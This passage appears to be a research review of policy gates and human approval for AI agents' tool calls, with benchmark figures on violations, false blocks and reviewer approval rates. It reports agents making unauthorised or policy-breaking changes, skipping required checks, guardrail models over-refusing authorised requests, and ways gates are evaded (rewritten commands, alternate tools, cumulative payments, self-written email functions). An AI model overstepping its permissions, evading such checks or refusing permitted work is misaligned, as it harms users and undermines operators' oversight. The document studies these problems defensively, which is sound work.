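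### What agents do after a refusal

A refusal prevents one wrong change, but the agent still has to finish the task. In task 48 of the airline set, the customer gives a false account to get a forbidden cancellation. Gated agents solved it in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without gates solved it in at most 1 of 16. Refusing the cancellation is most of what this task requires, because the booking should stay as it is. In task 39, the gpt-4o-mini agent needed a different plan but kept retrying despite the refusal, and it failed all five runs.

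How much a gate helps therefore depends on how well the agent responds to being refused. On the tasks where gates fired, gpt-4o-mini gained 25 successful runs and had 83 runs containing a refusal, or about 0.3 extra successes per run with a refusal. gpt-5.2 gained 30 successful runs and had 43 containing a refusal, or about 0.7. The comparison is crude, especially with only one set of gpt-5.2 runs, but it suggests that a stronger model makes better use of a refusal.

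The content of the refusal might matter too. Reddy and colleagues always gave a reason when they blocked a call, and they concede that the message, rather than the block, could explain part of their gain. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEANGUARD*. They used Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, to write 45 rules for the 43 agent tools in τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom domains. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no gate, a gate that only reported that the call had not run, and a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

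When a refusal gave no reason, agents often proposed the same call again. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls to attempt 141 different actions. When refusals included reasons, it made 144 blocked calls to attempt 104. Across all five models, the share of refused actions that agents later carried out properly, for example after asking the customer to confirm, was 5.5% without reasons and 9.1% with them. Most refused actions should never go ahead, so the ideal share is well below 100%.

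Sankar and colleagues also had a program search for a small correction to each refused call and prove that the rules would allow it. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, mostly by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the tests ended, so it is unknown whether agents would finish more tasks if the gate offered the corrections.

The JevAct experiments also suggest that some of the benefit of a refusal may come from making the agent reconsider, rather than from the check itself. They included a placebo that sends every proposed change back to the agent once, without checking it. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the placebo left success at 50.0%, while the real gate raised it to 72.0%. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the placebo raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 32.0% to 42.0%, as much as the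 real gate did. For that agent, a prompt to think again was apparently enough. Reddy and colleagues had no placebo, so some of their gain could also come from reconsidering, although that can hardly explain success on a task where the customer lies about the facts.

### Tools that already enforce their rules

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in front of τ²-bench's retail tools, where they expected no benefit because the tools already refuse many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the apparent loss came from a bug that made the gate refuse corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

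The second control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of multi-step tool use where bad calls usually return an error. A gate that checked whether calls fitted the tool descriptions never triggered in 200 test cases, and the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it. Other checks may still help on the same benchmark. JevAct used a judge model to check whether the user had requested each change and whether an error remained unresolved. The share of cases solved in all three attempts rose for all nine agents, though by only 0.1 points for one.

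Retail was also where Sankar and colleagues lost the most successful runs.

| Domain | No gate | Refusal without a reason | Refusal with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss is statistically significant when refusals give no reason (p = 0.007) but not when they give one (p = 0.21). One retail rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and blocked 158 calls, which may explain part of the retail loss.

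Yu and colleagues found no gain on retail tasks either, probably because of how the benchmark is scored. An agent that changes an order correctly but forgets to ask for confirmation breaks the policy, yet the database still ends up in the state that counts as correct. Blocking that change can't raise the score, though it may matter a great deal to the customer.

The airline gain in the table is uncertain. Sankar and colleagues ran each task only once per model and condition, and in a separate test of the 4-billion-parameter model with four runs per task, airline success fell by 3.7 points. Reddy and colleagues have much better evidence for an airline gain, but it applies to their own gates and comes mainly from one weak model.

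### Counting forbidden changes separately from success

A run can count as a success even if the agent broke a rule, so Sankar and colleagues counted violations separately. Without a gate, the agents made at least 33 changes that the Lean rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the gate, they made none, and the gate stopped 1,702 calls across the two gated conditions.

The 33 that Sankar and colleagues found looks small next to the 66.3% of airline changes that broke policy in Yu and colleagues' tests. Sankar and colleagues replayed recorded runs, in which they could not check whether the customer had consented. The live gate stopped 338 changes for lack of confirmation, so missing consent probably explains much of the gap.

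The count of zero violations follows from the design, since the gate and the count use the same rules. An LLM judge that read the full policy did find violations, in 9.7% of runs without a gate and 6.5% of runs with a gate that gave reasons. Sankar and colleagues examined the 88 flagged runs that make up the 6.5%. In some, the judge had ignored facts available to the gate, such as a record that the customer's phone was abroad. Others involved parts of the policy that no Lean rule covers, such as when to transfer a customer to a human. The true rate of remaining violations is therefore above zero and probably below 6.5%.

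### One rule in front of every change

A short rule set can be enough when one condition matters most. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated bank whose agent must verify a customer's identity before changing any record. They enforced this rule in two ways.

The first version was a state machine, a program that moves the conversation through fixed stages such as verification, planning and execution. It checked the customer's identity when the conversation entered the execution stage. But the program had to infer the current stage and sometimes got it wrong, so the check did not cover every change. Unauthorised changes occurred in 4.4% of tasks with the state machine and 4.3% without it, and the task success rate fell from 46.2% without it to 20.0% with it.

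The second version was an ordinary gate that let the agent plan freely but checked every call that changes a record. In 96 runs, none of these 467 calls went ahead before verification. The success rate was 49.0%, indistinguishable from the plain agent's 46.2%. The average cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents, partly because some conversations became longer.

This is good evidence that the gate belongs at the tool call rather than at a stage of the conversation. It is weaker evidence that gates have no side effects, because the plain agent broke the rule in only about four of its 93 tasks. Lim and colleagues tested this gate with only one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which received the relevant bank documents in its prompt.

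They also tried written instructions, giving the model three files that explain the bank's procedures. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of tasks with an unauthorised change fell from 41.7% to 15.6%, but the success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6%. Reddy and colleagues never tested whether firmer instructions could replace their gates. The Haiku result suggests that instructions can prevent many violations but still leave more than a bank would accept.

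### When strict rules stop most of the work

Sankar and colleagues also tried their system on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents in fields such as medicine, travel and finance. They allowed the agents to read certain records but not to change anything. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%. The gate let through no call that changed a record in any of the 289 direct and indirect attacks that still succeeded. The harm in those cases was in the agent's reply, for example a manipulated diagnosis.

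Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the legitimate tasks rarely required a change, it stayed at 75%. An agent with read-only access cannot book a flight, so the results reflect the permissions more than the gate. For the same reason, the low attack rates overstate the protection a working booking agent would get.

*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) found a similar trade-off with five rule sets in 225 runs. From the loosest set to one of the strictest, the share of violations prevented rose from 0% to 68.1%, and task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. The runs replayed recorded sequences of calls with faults and misuse added. A live agent might have completed more tasks because it could try another route after a refusal, which presumably isn't possible in a replay.

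### Code for the records, a judge for the conversation

Some rules depend on what a customer said, which state rules don't check. For these, JevAct uses a judge, a model that outputs only a probability of *yes* for each of a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. Before each change, compiled code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the tool results, and the judge answers questions such as whether the customer asked for the change. An answer counts as *no* only if the probability of *yes* is 5% or less. A formula then combines the answers so that, for instance, any one of several grounds for cancelling is enough. The system sends the change back if the code finds a violation or the formula is false.

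With GPT-4.1 on the airline tasks, the parts performed as follows:

| Gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and judge | 72.0% |

Each task ran once per condition, so the four-point difference between the last two rows amounts to only two tasks. Most of the gain came from code that reads the records. In a larger comparison of six agents on the airline tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two. The gate sent back few proposals from the stronger agents, averaging 0.08 per run for Claude Opus 4.6 compared with 0.39 for GPT-4.1.

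JevAct allows an agent two revisions and then carries out its next proposal without a check. This prevents agents from getting stuck as gpt-4o-mini did on task 39, but it also means the gate can't guarantee that it will block a forbidden change. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a mistaken seat change. For payments, a gate that keeps blocking forbidden changes and passes the case to a person is better.

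### When a rule helps

Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark on which gates like theirs could raise success and found none. Such a benchmark would need structured tool calls, tools that allow policy violations, rules that a program can check against the records, scoring by the final state, and tasks likely to lead the agent to break policy. WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, came closest. They added policy rules to it and tried five gates, but only one ever fired, because WorkBench tasks rarely lead an agent into a violation. The evidence that blocking calls can increase success therefore comes largely from one simulated airline.

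Scoring by the final state matters only for measuring the benefit. The other four conditions apply equally to a company that wants to use a gate, and the company also needs a correct rule and an agent that can continue after a refusal. A rough formula for the change in success is

v × r − f

where *v* is the share of runs in which the gate stops a forbidden change, *r* is the share of those that the agent then completes and would otherwise have failed, and *f* is the share of runs lost to false blocks. If the office agent's payment service already rejects payments to closed supplier accounts, a gate with the same rule has an *r* of about zero. If the service pays anyone, the gate is useful to the extent that the agent actually tries to pay closed accounts.

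A company should measure *v* on its own traffic, because test figures depend heavily on which model simulates the customer. Lim and colleagues found unauthorised changes in 32.0% of one model's tasks when a weak model simulated the customer, and in 10.4% when a stronger one did. The agent must also be capable enough to get as far as making changes. Three small open models in their tests made about half a change per task or fewer, compared with three to five for the larger models. One of the small models, Gemma-4, reached the step limit in 82 of 92 runs, and it repeated an identical call at least five times in each of those 82.

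A rare but serious mistake can justify a gate even if *v* is tiny and success falls slightly. But the gate will stop the mistake only if its rule describes what makes the call wrong. JevAct's developers labelled 260 proposed airline changes and found 101 incorrect. Of these, 42 passed every question compiled from the policy, because the policy permits many changes the customer never asked for.

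## What do the rules miss, and what legitimate work do they stop?

The 42 incorrect changes in the JevAct experiments passed because no rule described what was wrong with them. A missing rule is only one reason a bad call gets through a gate, and at least five could apply to the office agent.

| Cause of the miss | Example |
|---|---|
| No rule covers the case | The agent deletes the contracts folder |
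| The rule names one tool, but another has the same effect | The agent emails a payment order to the bank, while only `send_payment` needs approval |
| The wording differs from the pattern | The email orders the payment in words that the phrase rule doesn't list |
| Each step is allowed, but the sequence is not | The agent makes twelve payments of $900 in a month with a $10,000 budget |
| The agent skipped a required check | The agent pays an invoice without looking up whether somebody has already paid it |

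The payment in the last row may turn out to be correct, but it still counts as a miss because an agent with this habit will eventually pay an invoice twice.

### Missing rules and rules that name a tool

A company may believe a control covers a case when the control checks for something else. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) studied ClawHub, a public registry of skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent reads before doing a certain kind of job. Three scanners and a language model screen each skill for signs of malice. All four rated 29,257 skills clean, but Taneja and Weber's detector flagged 705 of these for telling the agent to do something that many companies forbid, usually to download a script and run it immediately. They checked 100 of the 705 by hand and found that the detector was right about 92, none of which showed any sign of malice.

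So the scanners probably hadn't made a mistake. An ordinary software installer can be acceptable at a two-person startup and forbidden at a bank, and a "clean" verdict doesn't reflect that difference. One publisher wrote 506 of the 705 skills, so the total makes the practice look more common than it is. The other 199 came from 134 publishers.

Rules based on what an agent is supposed to do have gaps too. Taneja and Weber recorded 144 commands that Claude Sonnet 5 ran while following 39 skills. Only two appeared word for word in the instructions, so a list of commands copied from the instructions would have left out nearly everything the agent ran. Fifty were of a kind not found in any of the instructions' code examples. All 50 were generic shell commands, so in this sample the agent did nothing more dangerous than its instructions.

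A rule that names a tool covers only that tool. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own function for sending email, which a rule on the official email tool does not cover. An operator can instead write rules about effects. Taneja and Weber's gate assigns each shell command to one of 33 classes of consequence, such as credential access or destructive action. If several classes match, it picks the most severe, and if none matches, it uses a generic shell class. The operator can then forbid destructive commands without listing them all, although the gate still has to recognise the effect from the text of the command.

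### Patterns and the wording they expect

Taneja and Weber tested this recognition with 59 rewritten commands, each with the same effect as a command that the gate classified correctly. The gate gave 75% of them a class at least as severe as the original's. The figure is 52% if each of the eight rewriting techniques counts equally, because the techniques that the gate handled well had the most cases. Taneja and Weber present the lower figure as their main result, which seems right because nobody knows how often each kind of rewriting occurs in practice.

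Rules about conversations can have the same weakness. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which presents the LLM verifier that Yu and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison, points out that another system's published airline policy tests for meaning by searching the text for hand-picked keywords. If a customer uses other words to agree to a change, the gate does not detect the agreement.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports the best test score for a pattern-based gate. The gate extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories and then applies the operator's policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's test suite before any of them ran.

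However, Yuan and colleagues built the suite themselves from documented attack techniques, and six of its seven categories are also categories of the gate's own patterns. The result is therefore good evidence that the patterns catch the attacks they describe, but weak evidence that they catch others. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their gate may miss new variants. The 48 attacks are also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from real attacks, a gate that misses 6% of attacks would still catch all 48 about one time in twenty.

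### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

A workflow can break a policy even when each of its steps passes its own check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this problem in regulated work such as insurance underwriting, where a series of agents collects information, analyses it and passes on a decision. One of the four forms it describes is the "cumulative sum violation". The office agent's twelve payments are presumably an example, since each is within the budget but the total exceeds it.

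A gate that checks one call at a time cannot catch an action whose effect comes only from several commands together. Taneja and Weber's gate recognised none of the three rewritten actions of this kind. They conclude that better patterns would not help, because the gate would have to keep track of earlier commands.

Kaptein and colleagues describe how a gate could do that. They write a rule as a function:

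π(agent, steps so far, proposed call, shared records) → [0, 1]

A rule returns the probability that the call breaks it, which is always 0 or 1 for a simple yes-or-no rule. A rule whose only inputs are the agent and the tool's name is a special case.

Rereading the whole history before every call would be slow, so the gate keeps a small record for each task and updates it after each step. The record might hold the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. Suppose the office agent can also read files, which the company grades from 0 (public) to 4 (secret):

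| Step | Highest sensitivity | Approval given | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts | 0 | No | 0 |
| The agent reads a price list of grade 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| The agent reads the salary file, grade 4 | 4 | No | 2 |

The agent now proposes an email to a supplier. One of Kaptein and colleagues' rules gives anything sent outside the company a score equal to the highest sensitivity so far divided by the maximum. The email scores 4/4, or 1, but would have scored 1/4 before the agent opened the salary file. The score doesn't depend on whether the email contains any salaries, so this rule will also stop harmless emails.

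Some violations involve more than one agent. At a bank, an advisory agent that has read about a pending deal might delegate a task to a trading agent, even though the two are supposed to be kept separate. Each agent's history may look fine on its own, so the gate also needs a shared record of what all the agents have read.

A record like this works only for the facts someone chose to include. The one in the table has no running total of payments, so it would miss the overspent budget. In Kaptein and colleagues' version, any human approval earlier in the task satisfies a rule for external actions, so approving one email would seem to allow every later one. Agentao avoids this by attaching each approval to a particular call. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unknown how many violations such a record would catch in practice.

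### Skipped checks in successful runs

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of skipped checks. It examines successful runs on τ²-bench with GPT 5.4 as the agent and counts the changes the agent made without first doing a look-up the policy requires, such as reading an order's status before cancelling it. Such a change is called a near miss because the final state of the database is still correct.

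| Share of changes that lacked a required look-up | Plain agent | With PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 25.4% | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| Retail | 47.6% | 47.3% | 34.7% |

The plain agent skipped a required look-up for a quarter of its airline changes and nearly half of its retail changes, all in runs that count as successes. The audit checks only whether the look-up happened, so an agent that reads a record and ignores it still passes.

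PolicyGuard compares each proposed change with a checklist, but it did not reduce near misses in retail, and the airline rate was higher with it than without. The higher rate may not mean that PolicyGuard made the agent more careless, because each rate covers only successful runs, and those runs differ between systems. Still, the information needed to detect a missing look-up was available when PolicyGuard checked the call. The read-before-write gate of Reddy and colleagues enforces such look-ups with ordinary code, though it also wrongly blocks some calls.

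PolicyGuide works earlier in the conversation. A language model first turns the written policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer writes, a second model finds the first step in the graph that the agent has not completed and tells the agent to do it next. For a booking, it might first tell the agent to ask for the customer's ID, then to look up the profile, and only much later to make the booking.

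Kang and colleagues also prove when checks of this kind are sufficient. Let *D* be the set of points at which an agent could first depart from the procedure, and *C* the points in *D* at which a check runs before the agent acts. Even a perfect check guarantees the procedure only if

C = D

A gate on changes covers only the policy violations that are themselves changes. That is nearly enough for the airline and retail policies, where 3 of 71 requirements depend on the order of steps, but in telecom 27 of 50 do. For example, a telecom agent must verify that a bill is marked as paid before telling the customer so. This duty arises after the payment, so a gate that runs before the payment tool can't enforce it.

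The look-up audit found no near misses in telecom, because it couldn't test most of these requirements. Two of the researchers therefore wrote a separate list of required steps and their order, and applied it to 160 runs per system.

| Telecom runs, out of 160 | Correct final result | Correct result and correct procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 79 | 28 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 |

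PolicyGuide clearly helps in telecom, but 52 of its successful runs still broke the procedure. With the guide, tasks also took more than five times as long and cost $0.34 to $0.56 more each. It mostly advises the agent rather than binding it, and its judgments come from a language model. A bank that must verify every customer would still need a strict gate for that one rule.

### Guardrails that refuse authorised requests

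A company that responds to misses by adding rules and reviewers will also stop more legitimate calls. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. Each scenario puts the same operation, such as a refund, in four situations. The evidence authorises the operation in two of them but not in the other two, for example because somebody has withdrawn permission. A guardrail that always refuses or always approves gets half of the cases wrong.

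The guardrails in this study are language models that read the policy and the evidence. Two of the eight configurations made no mistakes on 160 such cases. One used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and the other used Safeguard, an open OpenAI model for applying written policies.

Jing and colleagues then tested three models on 1,215 requests from the public examples of OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that decide who may do what in a computer system. They used the programs' decisions as the correct answers.

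| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Authorised requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Safeguard, which made no errors on the first test, denied 174 of the 767 authorised requests (23%), so a company that had run only the first test would have expected no false blocks. In one case, Safeguard refused to let an employee see an expense claim she had submitted herself, because her permission followed indirectly from her role as the submitter.

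In the last row, a request passes only if both reviewers approve it. Adding Safeguard removed Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong approval, along with 171 correct ones. That could be acceptable for large payments if a person checks every refusal, but it would be unreasonable for reading documents. A company whose permissions are already written for a program like Cedar should let that program decide instead, since it applies the same policy exactly.

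### Blocks caused by a failed review

A gate that fails closed also stops calls when its reviewer gives an answer the software can't read. These blocks look like refusals in the statistics. Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to explain its findings in a set format before giving a verdict, and compared this with a version in which the software enforced the format. Neither version let through any of the 80 forbidden operations, but the version without enforcement allowed only 10 of the 80 authorised operations, while the version with it allowed 71.

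The first version denied only 22 of the forbidden operations. It blocked the other 58 because its answers were unreadable. Its perfect safety score therefore came mostly from a fault, and a developer who looked only at blocked attacks would have had no reason to fix the fault.

With the format repaired, Qwen3.5-27B still denied five or six authorised operations in each repeated test without step-by-step reasoning. Jing and colleagues also compared the repaired version with one that requires only a verdict. In five of six comparisons, each version allowed some authorised requests that the other refused. They recommend that developers choose a list of legitimate requests in advance and reject any update that blocks one of them, even if total approvals rise.

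### When a hold is the intended result

Taneja and Weber also ran their gate with a live agent. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to install 53 skills that the registry had rated clean but whose instructions included a forbidden kind of action. The agent attempted such an action for 23 of them, and the gate stopped it in every case. With so few cases, the true blocking rate could be as low as 85%.

They decline to give a single rate of false blocks for this gate, which holds an action for approval if there is no record of the operator approving that class of action on that resource. They regard such holds as correct. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar kind of deployment, but much less so for everyday commands. At least 50 of the 144 commands in their other experiment fell into the generic shell class, so an operator who had to approve that class each time would have to approve at least a third of the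 commands.

Their solution is to stop asking after enough approvals. The gate counts approvals separately for each pair of resource and class, and one rejection resets the count to zero. Thirteen of the 33 classes, the most severe ones, always require a person. For the rest, the default is ten approvals in a row, which Taneja and Weber themselves consider too few. If a share *p* of such actions is bad, the chance that ten in a row are all fine is

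(1 − p)¹⁰

If 25.9% of the actions in a class are bad, the chance of ten good results in a row is still 5%, so ten good results don't rule out a class in which one action in four is bad. To rule out a rate above 5% with the same confidence, the gate would need 59 approvals, all with good results. For 1%, it would need 299. An operator who wants few misses must therefore first accept many holds for approval, at least for actions common enough to reach those numbers.

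### A 1% error rate over 50 calls

Yuan and colleagues also ran AEGIS on 500 harmless calls, and it stopped six (1.2%). That seems low, but a task can contain dozens of calls. If a gate wrongly stops a share *f* of legitimate calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a gate wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls (*f* = 1%) and a task makes 50 such calls (*n* = 50), the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. At AEGIS's measured rate, the chance is 45%. To keep it below 5%, the gate could wrongly block only about one legitimate call in a thousand, and a test with 500 calls is too small to confirm a rate that low.

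Real errors, however, are not independent. All six of AEGIS's false blocks were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resemble a common form of attack. The gate will repeatedly stop an agent that writes such queries, but may never stop one that only reads files. In the extreme case where every false block falls in the same few tasks, a 1% false-block rate would affect only 1% of tasks but make them impossible. Clustered errors are also easier to fix. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the particular database tool, which leaves the pattern active everywhere else.

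Even if the agent can still finish the task after a false block, the delay may matter. If an agent pays invoices overnight, a single hold can postpone all the payments until morning.

### The price of stricter rule sets

The average success rate can hide how much legitimate work false blocks stop. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a set of checks that a program compiles from the policy, on the airline tasks. On tasks where the agent had to refuse a forbidden change, success on a single try rose from 86.5% to 96.9%. On tasks that required a permitted change, it fell by about half, from 43.3% to 21.2%, but overall success fell by only 6.5 points.

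Sigdel and Baral found an even steeper loss with their five rule sets, each adding controls to the one before. They tested each set in 45 simulated runs.

| Controls | Violations prevented | Legitimate calls blocked | Runs completed (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Format checks on arguments | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Lists of allowed and forbidden tools | 0% | 0% | 16 |
| Limits on arguments, calls and costs | 59.7% | 6.7% | 6 |
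| Approvals and hiding of secrets | 68.1% | 6.7% | 3 |

Nearly all of the change comes from the limits on arguments, calls and costs. The second-to-last step reduced the number of completed runs by ten, a statistically significant drop. The last step prevented somewhat more violations and halved the number of completed runs, but neither difference is statistically significant.

False blocks explain only part of that loss. The limits also cap retries, so some runs probably failed because a tool broke down temporarily and wasn't tried again. The zeros are also strange, because the simulated misuse included arguments of the wrong type, which format checks should catch. The test or the checks may have had a fault. The table is good evidence that strict limits can stop most of the work in a simulation with frequent faults, but a company shouldn't use these percentages to predict its own losses.

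A rule set can also block legitimate work when no single rule seems too strict. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all the rules into the probability that a call breaks at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₖ)

If ten rules each give a call a score of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. A gate that stops anything above 0.3 would refuse this call, although each score on its own indicates that the call is almost certainly fine. The formula also treats the rules as independent, so it counts a fact twice when two rules react to it.

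Small edits to a policy can block legitimate work or allow actions that should be blocked. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agents' permissions, tested 67 systematic alterations of policies. It found that 22 made a legitimate workflow impossible, 5 allowed something they shouldn't, and 2 did both. Most of the others changed no result. Testing requests one at a time missed some of the lost workflows, because a workflow can fail even if the policy still permits each of its steps in some situation. Developers therefore have to test whole tasks after every change to the rules.

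Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new rule in a mode that only records the calls it would have stopped, then enforcing it after a review of realistic tasks. This identifies legitimate calls the rule would block, without disrupting users' work. Like any audit of stopped calls, it can't count the calls the rule should have stopped but didn't.

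## Do people catch bad calls when asked to approve them?

The protection that an approval requirement gives depends on which calls the gate sends to the reviewer and what the reviewer does with them:

share of bad calls stopped = a × r

Here *a* is the share of bad calls that the gate sends for approval, and *r* is the share of those that the reviewer refuses. Suppose the office agent proposes 50 bad calls in a year. Forty are payments, which wait for the finance manager's approval, so *a* is 80%. If she refuses 10 of the 40, *r* is 25%, and the approval requirement stops 20% of the bad calls. A test that counts every held call as stopped would report 80%.

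Sending more calls for approval raises the share *a* but can lower the share *r*, because a manager who answers a hundred requests a day may read each one less carefully.

### Approving out of habit

Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that occurs when people face many prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93%.

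These rates alone don't prove carelessness. If 3% of the commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate is only weak evidence of closer reading.

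Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that an agent that needs a click every ten seconds no longer saves any time. Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at riskier calls, those that write, delete or raise the agent's privileges. These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

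Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could lead to this. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, which brings *a* close to zero. In 31, the user approved a prompt that gave too little information, which lowers *r*. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine because it doesn't show what the script will do. At least six reports belong to both groups.

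The collection can't show how often review works. Users who refuse a harmful command have little reason to post a complaint about it, so successful refusals are mostly absent from the 290.

### How often reviewers refuse

To measure *r*, researchers must know which calls are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

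People at work might catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers weren't risking their own files. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing these prompts with an automated check. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the 47.7% of practitioners who say they read requests carefully. Even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve most of them.

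This weakens the case for gates that learn from approvals, such as Taneja and Weber's, which takes ten approvals in a row as a sign that a class of action is safe. If reviewers refuse only 13.6% of bad calls and decide on each call independently, a class of only bad actions still has a 23% chance of getting ten approvals in a row (0.864¹⁰). Salerno and colleagues also advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference.

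People did better in a shorter test with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second group saw only the actions a language model had flagged. A third group first wrote four rules, choosing *allow*, *ask* or *never* for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

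| | Approve everything | Model flags actions | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions sent to the person (*a*) | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Share of those refused (*r*) | 60% | 54% | 33% |
| Excess actions that a *never* rule blocked | none | none | 13% |
| Excess actions stopped in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Writing rules in advance led to fewer prompts but also less protection. This was because 114 of the 140 rules were *ask*, so participants still had to make most decisions, and they approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group.

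Part of the low refusal rate is a selection effect, because people who chose *never* had already removed actions they would have refused. Selection can't explain the difference in the last row, because that row includes the automatic blocks. After adjustment, the rule writers' stopping rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the people asked to approve every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule writers and the group with the model is less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment. Nobody knows why the rule writers approved more, but they may have felt that their own rules had already screened the action.

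In the first two groups, seven of every ten prompts concerned an excess action with the model's help, compared with seven of 18 without it. People refused roughly the same share in both groups, so fewer and better-chosen prompts did not make them more sceptical. However, participants spent only about two minutes on prompts, so they had little time to become fatigued.

Not every excess action is harmful. When asked about every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's figures therefore understate how well people block actions they really don't want.

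### What the reviewer sees

A careful reviewer can still approve a bad call if the approval prompt leaves out what makes it bad. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, but the call violates the user's instruction because the file's contents came from the raw invoice rows.

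Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions. That gives 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action;
- the same prompt with the exact arguments of the call;
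- the arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time;
- the same facts as in the log, arranged around one statement of what the pending action would do in combination with the earlier steps.

For the auditor's file, the last interface shows a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The statement doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the instruction above it.

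| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

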